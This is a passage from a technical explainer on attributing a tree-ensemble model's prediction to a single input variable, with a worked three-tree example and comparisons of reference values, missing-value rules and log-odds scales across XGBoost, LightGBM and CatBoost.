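# Attributing a tree-ensemble prediction to one input variable by comparing the trees that split on it

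## Tree ensembles and the question asked about one variable

A tree ensemble is a statistical model that predicts by combining the outputs of many decision trees, often several hundred. The two common kinds are the random forest, which averages the trees' outputs, and the gradient-boosted model, which adds them. Analysts use both mainly on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a variable. Tree ensembles remain strong and widely used baselines in healthcare and finance, according to *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026), a paper about the newer neural networks that compete with them.

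People often ask how much one input variable had to do with a tree ensemble's prediction. One direct way to find out is to change the variable's value, hold the other inputs fixed and compare the two predictions. Trees that never use the variable give the same output both times, so the difference comes entirely from the trees that do use it. The difference is easy to compute, but interpreting it takes more care because people can mean several different things when they ask what a variable did.

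### Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits. Each split compares one variable with a fixed number, the threshold. For example, a split might test whether a customer visited on more than 5 days. The case starts at the first split, the root, and each answer determines where it goes next. It stops at a leaf, an end point that holds the number the tree outputs.

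A tree's output changes in jumps, because raising a variable has no effect until it crosses a threshold. A case also passes through only the splits on its own path, so a tree can split on a variable without that split affecting the prediction for a particular case.

The thresholds and leaf values come from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes trees built by an algorithm that tries possible cuts and keeps the one that most reduces the variance of the outcomes within the two resulting groups. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. A leaf's value is the average outcome of the training cases that reach it.

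Leo Breiman introduced the random forest in 2001. His algorithm grows each tree separately on its own random sample of the training cases and considers only a random selection of the variables at each split, so the trees differ. The forest's prediction is the unweighted average of the trees' predictions. By default, the R package randomForest grows 500 trees, considers a third of the variables at each split, and does not split groups of fewer than five cases.

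Boosting builds its trees in sequence. As Natekin and Knoll (2013) describe in *Gradient boosting machines, a tutorial*, the procedure starts from a constant, then repeatedly computes the errors of the current ensemble, fits a new tree to those errors, and adds that tree multiplied by a step size. With squared-error loss, the errors are the outcomes minus the current predictions. For other losses, the new tree approximates the direction in which changing the predictions would reduce the loss fastest.

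The best-known software for this is XGBoost. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report that it was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of the competition site Kaggle. XGBoost scales down each new tree's output by a constant factor, which limits the influence of any one tree and leaves room for later trees to improve the model.

Because forests and boosted models are trained differently, a single tree's output represents something different in each. A tree in a forest gives a complete but crude forecast, while the fortieth tree in a boosted model corrects the combined forecast of the trees before it, so its output may well be negative. *Tree-based machine learning methods for predicting vehicle insurance claim size* describes the contrast in terms of weights, noting that in boosting a tree's weight depends on the trees already fitted.

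Once training is over, however, the order no longer matters, and both kinds of ensemble have the same form:

F(x) = F₀ + Σ wₘ hₘ(x), with the sum running over the trees m = 1, …, M.

Here x is the case, F(x) the prediction, F₀ a constant, hₘ(x) the output of tree m and wₘ the weight on that tree. In a random forest, F₀ is zero and every weight is 1/M. In a boosted model, F₀ is the starting constant and the weights are the step sizes. Chen and Guestrin's formula has no separate weights because XGBoost includes the shrinkage in the leaf values.

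The formula describes a numerical output, so in classification the sum may differ from what the user sees. A forest that classifies by majority vote outputs a label, while the sum corresponds to the share of trees voting for a class. A boosted classifier usually adds up scores and then converts the total into a probability, so a difference of 2 in the sum changes the probability by some other amount.

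Nobody can read a full-sized ensemble tree by tree. *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests* (Welling, Refsgaard and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a simplified set of rules can run to hundreds or thousands, with no way to tell which rules influence the predictions and which cancel out. Tree ensembles are still easier to interpret than most black boxes, because each split uses a single variable and the trees contribute additively. Some variants, such as rotation forests, combine several variables in each split, and Welling and colleagues could not apply their method to rotation forests directly.

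### A three-tree example

In this invented example, a games company predicts how many dollars each player will spend next month. It uses three variables: S, the number of messages the player has received from friends; A, the number of days played; and B, the number of purchases so far. The model has a constant of 10 and three trees, each with a weight of 1.

| Ensemble member | Rule | Output at S = 6, A = 7, B = 3 |
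|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0 if A is at most 5; otherwise 2 if S is at most 2, and 8 if S is above 2 | 8 |
| Tree 2 | 1 if S is at most 4, otherwise 3 | 3 |
| Tree 3 | 0 if B is at most 1, otherwise 4 | 4 |

The last column describes a player with 6 messages, 7 days and 3 purchases. This player is the explained input x, the case whose prediction someone wants to understand. In tree 1, the player has more than 5 days and so reaches the split on S, where 6 messages exceed the threshold of 2, which gives 8. In tree 2, the 6 messages exceed the threshold of 4, which gives 3. Tree 3 does not use S and gives 4, because 3 purchases are more than 1. The prediction is 10 + 8 + 3 + 4 = 25.

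Tree 1 contains an interaction, which is the part of two variables' joint effect that neither produces alone. The number of messages from friends changes the tree's output only for players who played on more than 5 days. For someone who played on 3 days, the tree gives 0 whether friends sent no messages or fifty.

### Four questions about S

Someone at the company who asks how much the messages matter for this player could have any of these questions in mind:

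1. How would this prediction change if S were different? Running the model again with another value of S, and subtracting, answers this.
2. How much of this prediction belongs to S, how much to A and how much to B? Additive attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, give each variable a share.
3. How much accuracy does S add? Here the usual method is to build the model with and without S and compare the errors on new cases.
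4. What do messages cause in the world? That takes an experiment that varies the messages, or an analysis of existing data under explicit causal assumptions.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish between a changed prediction, lost accuracy and a causal effect. An algorithm can put a lot of weight on a variable that has no causal effect, and an auditor would want to know that. They also explain why it is easy to find out how a prediction would change if a variable had a different value. The analyst can run the model on the new value, whereas learning how the real outcome would change usually requires gathering data.

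In the example, changing the number of messages from 6 to 5 would leave the prediction at 25, because 5 is still above both thresholds. With 3 messages, the prediction would drop to 23, because tree 2's output would fall from 3 to 1.

Attributing a prediction to its variables is different from asking how the prediction would change if a variable changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as breaking a single prediction into contributions from each variable. In SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the contributions and a base value must add up exactly to the prediction, whereas what-if changes need not add up to any particular total.

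With no messages, Tree 1's output would fall from 8 to 2, a loss of 6; with only 2 days played, it would fall from 8 to 0, a loss of 8. These losses add up to 14, but the tree contributed only 8. Mase and colleagues compare this to a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes when each of ten issues may have lost her more votes than that, which makes it hard to call any one issue the reason she lost. Dividing a joint effect among variables requires a rule, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every such rule rests on assumptions.

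A positive share also does not mean that raising the variable would raise the prediction. When the baseline is an inactive player who gets no messages, S earns a positive share of the 25, but going from 6 messages to 60 would not change the prediction, because no tree has a threshold on S above 4. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves much more generally that, for moderately rich classes of models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes in a variable. The theorem's assumptions fit neural networks most naturally, so it may not fully apply to a small tree ensemble. The paper's practical advice still applies, which is to query the model directly to find out how it responds to a change.

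When variables overlap, the accuracy a variable adds can differ from both. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a prediction that averages two identical variables. Imagine that the company also counts message notifications, that this count always equals S, and that the model relies on the two equally. Changing S alone would move the prediction, but a model without S could predict just as well from the notifications, so S adds no accuracy. Raskutti and colleagues call the effect on the prediction functional relevance and the gain in accuracy risk-based relevance. They warn against using methods interchangeably, or benchmarking them against each other, unless the methods target the same notion.

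A real cause can add nothing to a model's accuracy if it affects the outcome only through another variable that the model already contains. For example, messages (S) might bring players back for more days (A), and the extra days might lead them to spend. Once the model includes A, adding S may barely improve its predictions, even though sending more messages would increase spending. In one of the simulated systems in *FADO* (2026), a paper on causal explanations for tabular data, a variable has low SHAP importance even though manipulating it would have a large effect on the outcome. It is at least as tempting to make the opposite error and treat a predictive variable as a cause. Keen players may both attract more messages and spend more, in which case S could change the prediction a great deal even if the messages don't increase spending.

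### Where the "difference of sub-trees" comes from

The comparison of trees that split on one variable comes from *Measuring Social Influence with Networked Synthetic Control* (2025). To measure how much people influence one another's behavior, Chang starts from the general form above, a constant plus a weighted sum of base models, and writes the effect of a social variable as a weighted "difference of sub-trees". Arithmetically, the expression works for any variable in any ensemble of this form, and it gives the answer to the what-if question. The sub-tree difference for S is the prediction at x minus the prediction with S set to some reference value, summed over the trees that split on S.

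Chang's term "sub-trees" is confusing because it refers to whole trees, each one component of the ensemble. A subtree is normally part of a single tree, everything from some split downwards. Ishwaran uses the word that way in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests* (2007), where a subtree for a variable begins at a split on that variable. By that definition, the S-subtree of tree 1 is only the lower part, with the leaves 2 and 8, whereas Chang's sub-tree is all of tree 1, including its root split on A.

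The two readings give the same result for the explained input because the player's path goes through the split on S. They differ for a player with 6 messages who played on only 3 days. Reading "sub-tree" as the branch means subtracting one leaf from the other, which attributes 8 − 2 = 6 to S. But the whole tree outputs 0 for this player at every value of S, so it contributes zero to the difference.

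## Computing the difference from the trees that split on the variable

An analyst can get the sub-tree difference for S by running the whole model twice or by running only the trees that split on S. To see why both give the same number, write the prediction as F(X, S), where X stands for all the inputs except S, and take zero as the reference value. Then separate the trees that split on S from the trees that don't:

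F(X, S) = F₀ + Σ wₘ hₘ(X) (trees without S) + Σ wₘ hₘ(X, S) (trees with S)

F(X, 0) = F₀ + Σ wₘ hₘ(X) (trees without S) + Σ wₘ hₘ(X, 0) (trees with S)

The constant and the first sum are the same in both lines, so they disappear when the second line is subtracted from the first:

F(X, S) − F(X, 0) = Σ wₘ [hₘ(X, S) − hₘ(X, 0)], with the sum running over the trees that split on S.

Nothing here depends on the zero, and any other reference value would do. In the example, setting S to 0 lowers the prediction from 25 to 17:

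| Part of the model | Output at S = 6 | Output at S = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tree 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Tree 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tree 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 17 | 8 |

The cancellation depends on X staying the same. Suppose players who receive no messages usually make only one purchase, so the analyst lowers B to 1 along with S. Tree 3 never splits on S, but its output falls from 4 to 0, and the trees that split on S no longer account for the whole change.

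The derivation in *Measuring Social Influence with Networked Synthetic Control* follows the same steps but omits the brackets around the terms it subtracts. As printed, the line adds the constant a second time instead of cancelling it, which would give 28 in the example. The final formula is correct. The paper's conclusion describes the models that cancel as those without "an interaction with S", which could mislead a reader who takes "interaction" in its usual statistical sense. The trees that cancel are those that do not split on S. Tree 2 splits on S alone, so it contains no interaction, but it still contributes 2 of the 8 dollars.

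Chang arrives at the ensemble formula by analogy with linear regression. If S appears in a linear model only in the term βS, all other terms cancel and the difference is βS. If the model also contains products of S with other variables, those terms remain, and the difference depends on the person's other characteristics. Tree ensembles usually resemble this second case, as tree 1 does in the example.

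According to the paper's abstract, the cancellation reduces computation for any ensemble model. The simulations don't test this because they use only linear regressions, with and without interactions, on networks of 10,000 people with about four connections each. The amount of computation the formula saves depends on how many trees split on the variable, and the evidence on that number comes from other research.

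### Where the two versions of a case separate

A tree can split on S and still contribute nothing for a particular player. Consider two versions of the player, one with the actual 6 messages and one with none. They match on every other variable, so only a split on S can send them down different branches. If no split on their path separates them, they end at the same leaf.

If the player has played on only 2 days, neither version reaches the split on S in tree 1, so tree 1 gives both the same output. The prediction is then 17 with 6 messages and 15 with none, and the whole difference of 2 comes from tree 2.

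Even when both versions reach a split on S, they may still fall on the same side of its threshold. If the comparison were with 3 messages, both versions of the original player would exceed the threshold of 2 in tree 1 and get 8. A larger tree may also split on S several times along one path. The first split might test whether S is above 10, which leaves the two versions together, and a later one might test whether S is above 2, which separates them.

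Once the two versions separate at a split on S, they follow different branches of the tree and reach different leaves. Those branches may split on different variables, such as the number of purchases in one and the number of days in the other. The size of the tree's contribution can therefore depend on other variables tested after the split on S. The contribution is zero if the two leaves hold the same value.

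*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) uses the same idea in a more general algorithm for Shapley values. The algorithm compares the explained input with a reference case that may differ from it in every variable. Where both cases take the same branch at a split, it follows only that branch. The first time a split on a given variable separates them, it explores both branches, because it must also account for mixtures of the two cases. When only S differs, there are no mixtures, and the algorithm reduces to following two paths and subtracting one leaf's value from the other's.

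The single comparison therefore takes very little computation within each tree. A symmetric tree of depth 8 has 255 splits and 256 leaves, but two versions of a case can pass through at most 15 of the splits between them, since they share the first and then each pass through up to seven more.

### The procedure and its cost

The procedure has a preparatory step, which the analyst runs once per model, and a comparison step, which the analyst repeats for each case:

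```
ONCE PER MODEL
for each tree m:
    for each variable v that tree m splits on:
        add m to trees_using[v]

FOR A CASE x, A VARIABLE v AND A REFERENCE VALUE r
y = copy of x with v set to r
total = 0
for each tree m in trees_using[v]:
    node = root of tree m
    while node is a split, and x and y take the same branch:
        node = next node on that branch
    if node is a split:              # x and y separate here
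        leaf_x = leaf that x reaches from node
        leaf_y = leaf that y reaches from node
        total = total + weight[m] * (value(leaf_x) - value(leaf_y))
return total
```

In the example, the list for S contains trees 1 and 2. In tree 1, both versions of the player go right at the root, because 7 days is more than 5, and separate at the next split, which adds 8 − 2 = 6 to the difference. In tree 2, they separate at the root, which adds 3 − 1 = 2. Tree 3 isn't on the list, so the procedure skips it. The procedure takes five threshold comparisons, while two full predictions take eight.

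Let M be the number of trees in the model and M_S the number that split on S. Two full predictions follow 2M paths from root to leaf. The procedure follows at most 2M_S paths, going through the shared part of each pair only once. If 30 of 300 trees split on S, it follows at most 60 paths instead of 600. Building the lists takes one pass through all the splits in the model.

The analyst usually already has the prediction at x, which makes the saving smaller. The alternative is then one more full prediction, which follows M paths, so the procedure is sure to need fewer paths only if fewer than half the trees split on S. If the analyst has also kept each tree's output at x, the procedure needs only the M_S paths for the changed case.

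For one player, the time saved hardly matters, because a computer can follow a few hundred short paths almost instantly. The library's own prediction function may well be faster than a hand-written loop over a few trees, and calling it twice is also less error-prone.

The saving matters when an analyst needs many differences. Social value, the measure of social influence that Williams and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Chang analyzes, requires one for every person in a network. With 100,000 people and 300 trees, computing two predictions per person means following 60 million paths. If only 30 of the trees split on S, the procedure requires at most 6 million. The number of comparisons also grows quickly when an analyst repeats the calculation for every variable or tries many reference values.

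Some of that repetition is unnecessary, because only the thresholds matter. With zero messages as the reference value, the example model has just four possible differences:

| Days played (A) | S at most 2 | S above 2, at most 4 | S above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Above 5 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The number of purchases doesn't appear, because neither tree that uses S splits on B. An analyst could work out these six cells once and look up the answer for every player. In a realistic model, a table for the whole ensemble would have too many cells to manage, but the same shortcut can work for one tree at a time.

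### How many trees use a variable

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurements of how many trees use a given variable, in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. They used three boosting libraries and four public data sets to train models that predict the temperature at which materials become superconducting, the control of an F-16's ailerons, the popularity of online news articles, and whether particle collisions produced Higgs bosons. In the trained models, they counted the trees that split on each variable and the distinct variables in each tree.

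| Data set | Library | Trees | Trees that split on a variable, on average | Share of trees | Distinct variables per tree, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity (81 variables) | CatBoost | 300 | 27.7 | 9% | 7.5 |
| | LightGBM | 300 | 85.5 | 28% | 23.1 |
| | XGBoost | 300 | 92.7 | 31% | 25.0 |
| Ailerons (40 variables) | CatBoost | 50 | 7.5 | 15% | 6.0 |
| | LightGBM | 50 | 14.0 | 28% | 11.2 |
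| | XGBoost | 40 | 2.0 | 5% | 2.0 |
| Online News (58 variables) | CatBoost | 167 | 19.9 | 12% | 6.9 |
| | LightGBM | 88 | 32.8 | 37% | 21.6 |
| | XGBoost | 88 | 27.0 | 31% | 17.8 |
| Higgs (28 variables) | CatBoost | 1,000 | 251.3 | 25% | 7.0 |
| | LightGBM | 1,000 | 636.7 | 64% | 17.8 |
| | XGBoost | 1,000 | 524.9 | 52% | 14.7 |

The average share of trees that split on a variable equals the average number of distinct variables per tree divided by the total number of variables. In the CatBoost model for superconductivity, for example, a tree uses on average 7.5 of the 81 variables, so the share is about 9%. The procedure therefore reduces computation most when the data have many variables and each tree uses few of them. Compared with two full predictions, it cuts the number of paths by a factor of about 20 for the XGBoost model of the ailerons, whose trees have fewer than four leaves on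 average. The factor is only about 1.6 for the LightGBM model of the Higgs data.

The libraries differ because they grow trees differently. CatBoost uses the same variable and threshold for every split at a given level, so a tree of depth 8 can contain at most eight variables. XGBoost also grows its trees level by level but can choose a different split for each node. LightGBM extends one leaf at a time, which tends to produce deeper and less symmetric trees. The three libraries' predictions still agreed closely on most of the data sets, so two models that predict almost equally well can require very different amounts of computation.

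To compute the difference for every variable in the CatBoost model for superconductivity, rerunning the whole model for each of the 81 variables and once for the original case follows 24,600 paths. Keeping each tree's original output and rerunning, for each variable, only the trees that split on it reduces this to about 2,500.

These figures are averages over all the variables in a model, but the variable someone wants to explain is often one that the model relies on heavily. Such a variable probably appears in more trees than most, so the saving for it would probably be smaller than the table suggests. On the other hand, Filom and colleagues did not restrict how many variables each tree could choose from. XGBoost and LightGBM both have a setting for this, and using it would tend to reduce the number of trees that contain any given variable.

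The experiments also don't include random forests. Forest trees often grow much deeper than boosted ones, so with only a few variables, nearly every tree may split on S. The list of relevant trees would then exclude almost none of them. Following the shared part of each path only once would still save some work, because many players would never reach a split that separates the two versions.

### The same cancellation in other attribution methods

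Filom and colleagues show that the cancellation also applies to a broad family of methods that includes Shapley values. These methods consider more than one comparison. They ask how the prediction changes when S joins a coalition K, a set of other variables held at their actual values, while the remaining variables take values from the data. They then combine the answers for all the coalitions in a weighted sum. For an ensemble, with each tree's weight included in its output, the result is:

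attribution of S = Σ (trees m that split on S) Σ (coalitions K of the other variables in tree m) c(K) × [vₘ(K and S) − vₘ(K)]

Here vₘ(K) is the average output of tree m when the variables in K keep their actual values, and c(K) is the weight the method gives to coalition K. The outer sum again leaves out trees that don't split on S, and the inner sum leaves out coalitions that differ only in variables the tree never uses. The sub-tree difference makes only one of these comparisons, holding all the other variables at their actual values and using a single reference value for S.

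The formula requires three properties of the attribution method, all of which Shapley values have. The attribution for a sum of trees must equal the sum of the attributions for each tree, a variable that does not affect the output must receive zero, and adding such a variable must leave the other attributions unchanged.

For these methods, the reduction in computation can be very large, because the number of coalitions doubles with every variable. With 81 variables, 2⁸⁰ coalitions, or about 10²⁴, exclude S. A CatBoost tree of depth 8 has at most 128 such coalitions, and on average 28 trees in the superconductivity model split on a given variable, which leaves about 3,500 terms. But a LightGBM tree with 23 variables still has about 4 million coalitions, so enumerating them for every tree would be slow.

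Explainable Boosting Machines are at the other extreme. They are boosted models in which each tree uses only one or two variables, so each tree that contains S has at most two coalitions. The sub-tree difference is just as easy to read for these models. It is the change in the part of the model that uses S alone, plus the changes in the parts that combine S with one other variable.

The result holds only for "marginal" methods, which replace the missing variables without regard to the values of the others. "Conditional" methods take correlations into account, so they can give a variable a non-zero attribution even if no tree splits on it. As in the example with B, where purchases changed along with messages, knowing S may provide information about the other inputs, and that information can change the expected output of trees that don't split on S.

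Filom and colleagues also prove that marginal attributions for a tree stay constant within each cell of a grid formed by its thresholds, much as the differences do in the small table above. For CatBoost models, each leaf corresponds to one cell, so they can calculate the Shapley values for every leaf in advance. For the Higgs model with 1,000 trees, building the tables took 51 seconds without parallel processing, and explaining 100 cases then took 0.07 seconds.

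### Using the right trees, weights and inputs

The weights are easy to get wrong because libraries store leaf values differently. XGBoost's leaf values already include the step size, also called the learning rate, so multiplying them by a step size of 0.1 again would turn a difference of 8 into 0.8. The multiplication is needed only if the library stores the leaf values unscaled.

In a random forest, each tree's weight is one divided by the total number of trees, including those that never split on S. If the three example trees formed a forest, the predictions would be 5 with 6 messages and 7/3 with none, a difference of 8/3, or about 2.67. Averaging over only the two trees that use S would wrongly give 4. Laberge and Pequignot apply the same rule to Shapley values, averaging each variable's values over the whole forest.

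The list must also contain the same trees as the model that made the prediction. XGBoost can predict with only some of its boosting rounds, for example those up to the round that performed best on held-out data. If the list included the later trees, the attribution would explain a different model.

The single starting constant normally cancels, but according to its documentation, XGBoost lets users replace it with a "base margin", which can come from another model. If that other model also uses S, changing S changes the base margin, and the XGBoost trees account for only part of the difference. The analyst then has to recalculate the base margin for the changed case.

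Zero can also cause trouble, because some software treats it as a missing value. Data with many zeros often come in a sparse format, which records only the other entries. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that its trees treat the unrecorded entries as missing, and that the training data determine which branch missing values take. A player with no recorded messages might therefore take the branch for more than 2 messages in tree 1. That tree would then output 8 for both versions, and its contribution would fall from 6 to 0. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* explain that it instead counts unrecorded entries as zeros, unless the user turns on a setting that makes all zeros missing. The safest approach is to store the reference value in the same format as the training data and check which branch it takes.

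Some variables occupy several columns. Suppose the games company also records whether a player uses a phone, a console or a PC. Many tree libraries accept only numbers, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Comparing a phone player with a PC player then means changing two columns at once, and the relevant trees are all those that split on either column.

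Changing the columns separately can give a different answer from changing them together. A tree might test the phone column first and output 5 for phone players, 1 for PC players and 3 for everyone else. Moving a player from phone to PC changes both columns and lowers the output from 5 to 1, a difference of 4. Setting only the phone column to 0 lowers the output to 3, because the player now appears to use neither a phone nor a PC. Setting only the PC column to 1 changes nothing, because the player still reaches the leaf for phone players. The two separate differences add up to 2.

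For Shapley values, Laberge and Pequignot treat all the columns that encode a categorical variable as a single variable and replace them together. Filom and colleagues warn that adding up the columns' separate Shapley values, a common practice, does not generally give the Shapley value of the original variable. The procedure for the sub-tree difference stays the same except that the changed case y gets new values in all the affected columns, and the loop goes through every tree that splits on at least one of them.

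The same applies to columns that the company calculates from S. If the model also uses messages per day, setting messages to zero while leaving messages per day unchanged describes an impossible player. The simplest approach, where possible, is to change the original record and rerun the whole data preparation.

### Scores and probabilities

When a boosted classifier predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the sum of its trees is usually the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The cancellation identity holds for the log-odds but not for the probability, because the conversion between them is not linear. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by a lot or a little, depending on the starting log-odds.

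Suppose the company uses the same three trees to predict whether a player will spend anything next month, with a constant of −13 instead of 10. The player's log-odds are 2 with 6 messages and −6 with none. The difference is still 8, which corresponds to an increase in probability from 0.2% to 88.1%, or about 88 percentage points.

Another player has the same messages and days but only one purchase. Tree 3 gives 0 instead of 4, so the log-odds are −2 and −10. The difference is still 8, but the probability rises only from almost zero to 11.9%. Tree 3 changes the effect of S on the probability by about 76 percentage points, even though it never splits on S. With the original constant of 10, both players would have probabilities so close to 1 that the messages would make no visible difference.

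The trees with S are still enough to calculate the change in log-odds, d. To get the change in probability, the analyst also needs the case's full log-odds, F(x):

change in probability = σ(F(x)) − σ(F(x) − d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The subtraction has to be done on the trees' raw outputs, because converting each one to a probability first would give a meaningless result. XGBoost's *Demo for prediction using individual trees and model slices* starts from the constant on the log-odds scale, adds each tree's raw output, and converts only the total to a probability. The code then checks that the result matches the full model's prediction.

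Analysts who run the whole model twice must also choose between log-odds and probabilities, since prediction functions often return probabilities by default. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all have an option to return the raw sum instead. A difference of d in log-odds multiplies the odds by eᵈ, whatever the other trees contribute. A difference of 8 multiplies the odds by about 2,981, even for a player whose probability of spending barely changes.

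A random forest that averages its trees' class probabilities does not have this problem. It averages on the probability scale, so the identity applies directly to the predicted probability.

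## Choosing the value the variable is compared with

The difference of 8 dollars compares the player's 6 messages with none at all. Against other reference values, the same two trees give other answers:

| Reference value for S | Prediction | Difference from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 messages | 17 | 8 |
| 3 or 4 messages | 23 | 2 |
| 5 or more messages | 25 | 0 |

All three answers are correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should be instead.

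A full-sized ensemble has more thresholds than the example and usually smaller jumps, but its predictions also stay flat below the lowest threshold and above the highest.

An analyst can average over many values instead of relying on one. Suppose 55% of the company's players have at most 2 messages, 20% have 3 or 4, and 25% have more. If the analyst gives this player each of those message counts in turn, the average prediction is 0.55 × 17 + 0.20 × 23 + 0.25 × 25 = 20.2, which is 4.8 below the player's actual prediction of 25.

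### What speaks for each choice

To compare the options, suppose also that the mean number of messages is 3, and that players who played on more than 5 days tend to get more messages than other players. Of these active players, 20% have at most 2 messages, 30% have 3 or 4, and 50% have more than 4.

| What the 6 messages are compared with | Prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 17 | 8 |
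| The median, which is at most 2 messages | 17 | 8 |
| The mean, 3 messages | 23 | 2 |
| A particular player with 5 messages | 25 | 0 |
| The message counts of all players, averaging the predictions | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| The message counts of active players, averaging the predictions | 22.8 | 2.2 |

Zero suits a count because it means "none", so the difference shows how much the prediction depends on the player having any messages. It is a poor choice for blood pressure or body temperature, because nobody has a value of zero. If the analyst has standardized the data by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, zero stands for the mean, and setting S to zero would give a difference of 2 instead of 8.

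A typical value is easy to explain, but the mean and the median can lie on different sides of a threshold, as they do here. The prediction at the mean number of messages is 23, while the mean prediction is 20.2. In a linear model without interactions they would be equal, because subtracting either from the prediction being explained gives the coefficient times the variable's distance from its mean. People used to linear models may not expect the choice between them to matter.

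Using a specific person's value suits questions about why two people's predictions differ. For example, a manager might ask why the model predicts 25 dollars for this player and only 11 for a newcomer with no messages, 2 days and no purchases. Giving the player the newcomer's message count lowers the prediction to 17, which accounts for 8 dollars of the 14-dollar difference. The other 6 dollars come from days and purchases. This comparison uses a value that somebody really has, but the answer may apply only to the person chosen.

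A background sample is a set of reference cases, usually from the training data. The analyst computes the difference against each case's value of S and takes the average. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional Shapley values are likewise averages of the values for single reference cases. The separate differences are worth looking at before averaging them. The 4.8 is an average of differences of 8, 2 and 0, and no single message count produces it. If some replacements raise the prediction and others lower it, the average can be near zero even for a variable that the prediction depends on heavily.

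The sample must also be large enough. The separate differences in the example have a standard deviation of 3.6, so 100 randomly drawn reference cases give a standard error of 0.36, and 1,000 give 0.11. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of a camera on the Hubble Space Telescope, cites the SHAP documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 cases and reports no improvement in reliability beyond 250. When only one variable is replaced, the analyst doesn't need to sample and can compute the average exactly by counting the training cases between each pair of neighboring thresholds.

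A larger sample can't make up for drawing from the wrong group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background distribution as part of the definition of the quantity the analyst estimates. If the games company samples only active players, adding more cases will bring the answer closer to 2.2 rather than 4.8.

The comparison with active players roughly approximates a draw conditional on the other variables, which replaces S only with values found among similar players. The difference is smaller because active players tend to have many messages. For an exact draw, the analyst would need to know how messages vary among players with 7 days and 3 purchases. Few players may match on both, and with dozens of variables probably none would. The analyst then has to decide which players count as similar, or fit a second model that predicts the distribution of S. *A Comparative Study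 of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) lists this extra modeling as a disadvantage of the conditional approach.

### One player's curve and the average curve

Plotting one player's prediction against every possible value of S gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Despite its name, the curve doesn't condition on similar cases, because the other inputs stay fixed. The example player's curve is a staircase with steps at 17, 23 and 25. Each difference against a single reference value is the vertical distance between two points on this curve. The 4.8 is the distance between the curve's height at 6 messages and its average height, where the average weights each message count by how common it is.

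A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves of all N players:

PD(s) = (1/N) Σ F(Xᵢ, s), with the sum running over the players i = 1, …, N.

Trees that never split on S raise or lower the whole curve without changing its shape. Suppose 40% of players are active. Between the lowest and highest steps, their ICE curves rise by 8 and the other players' curves rise by 2, so the partial dependence curve rises by 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which understates the rise for every active player and overstates it for everyone else.

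The 4.4 and the 4.8 are averages over different things. The partial dependence curve fixes the number of messages and averages over players. The comparison with a background sample fixes the player and averages over numbers of messages, so only this second average explains the prediction for this player.

### Why zero is not the same as missing

If S is marked as missing, the tree still needs a rule for sending the case left or right at every split on S, so marking it as missing is not a neutral way to remove it from the prediction.

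In XGBoost, the branch that training assigns to missing values can differ from split to split. Suppose the company often fails to record messages for console players, and that active console players spend a lot. XGBoost might then learn to send missing values to the branch for more than 2 messages in tree 1, where only active players reach the split on S. In tree 2, where all players reach the split, it might learn to send them to the branch for at most 4. With S missing, the trees give 8 and 1, and the prediction is 10 + 8 + 1 + 4 = 23. The difference is 2, compared with 8 for zero messages. The difference of 2 partly reflects which players lacked a message count in the training data.

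If S had no missing values in training, there was nothing to learn from, and libraries fall back on different rules. A LightGBM developer, replying to AlbertoEAF (2020), in *What happens with missing values during prediction?*, explained that the library then converts a missing number to zero. The histogram-based boosting in scikit-learn sends it to whichever branch received more training cases. According to CatBoost's *Missing values processing*, that library's default mode, "Min", places missing values below all others, and its "Max" mode places them above all others. Applied to the example trees, these rules give every answer in the first table of this section:

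| Rule for a missing S | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, with the learned branches described above | 8 | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| LightGBM, no missing values in training | 2 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| scikit-learn, no missing values in training | 8 | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| CatBoost, "Min" | 2 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| CatBoost, "Max" | 8 | 3 | 25 | 0 |

XGBoost has a parameter that sets which value counts as missing, so a user who sets it to 0 makes zero and missing identical. LightGBM treats any category that did not occur in training as missing, so an invented category such as "no device" isn't a neutral reference value either.

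A missing value is a sensible reference when the real alternative is having no value. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost to predict whether students would answer questions correctly, partly from their past accuracy. A student has no past accuracy before the first question, so the researchers left the value missing rather than entering zero, which would describe a student who had got everything wrong.

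### Combinations that never occur in the data

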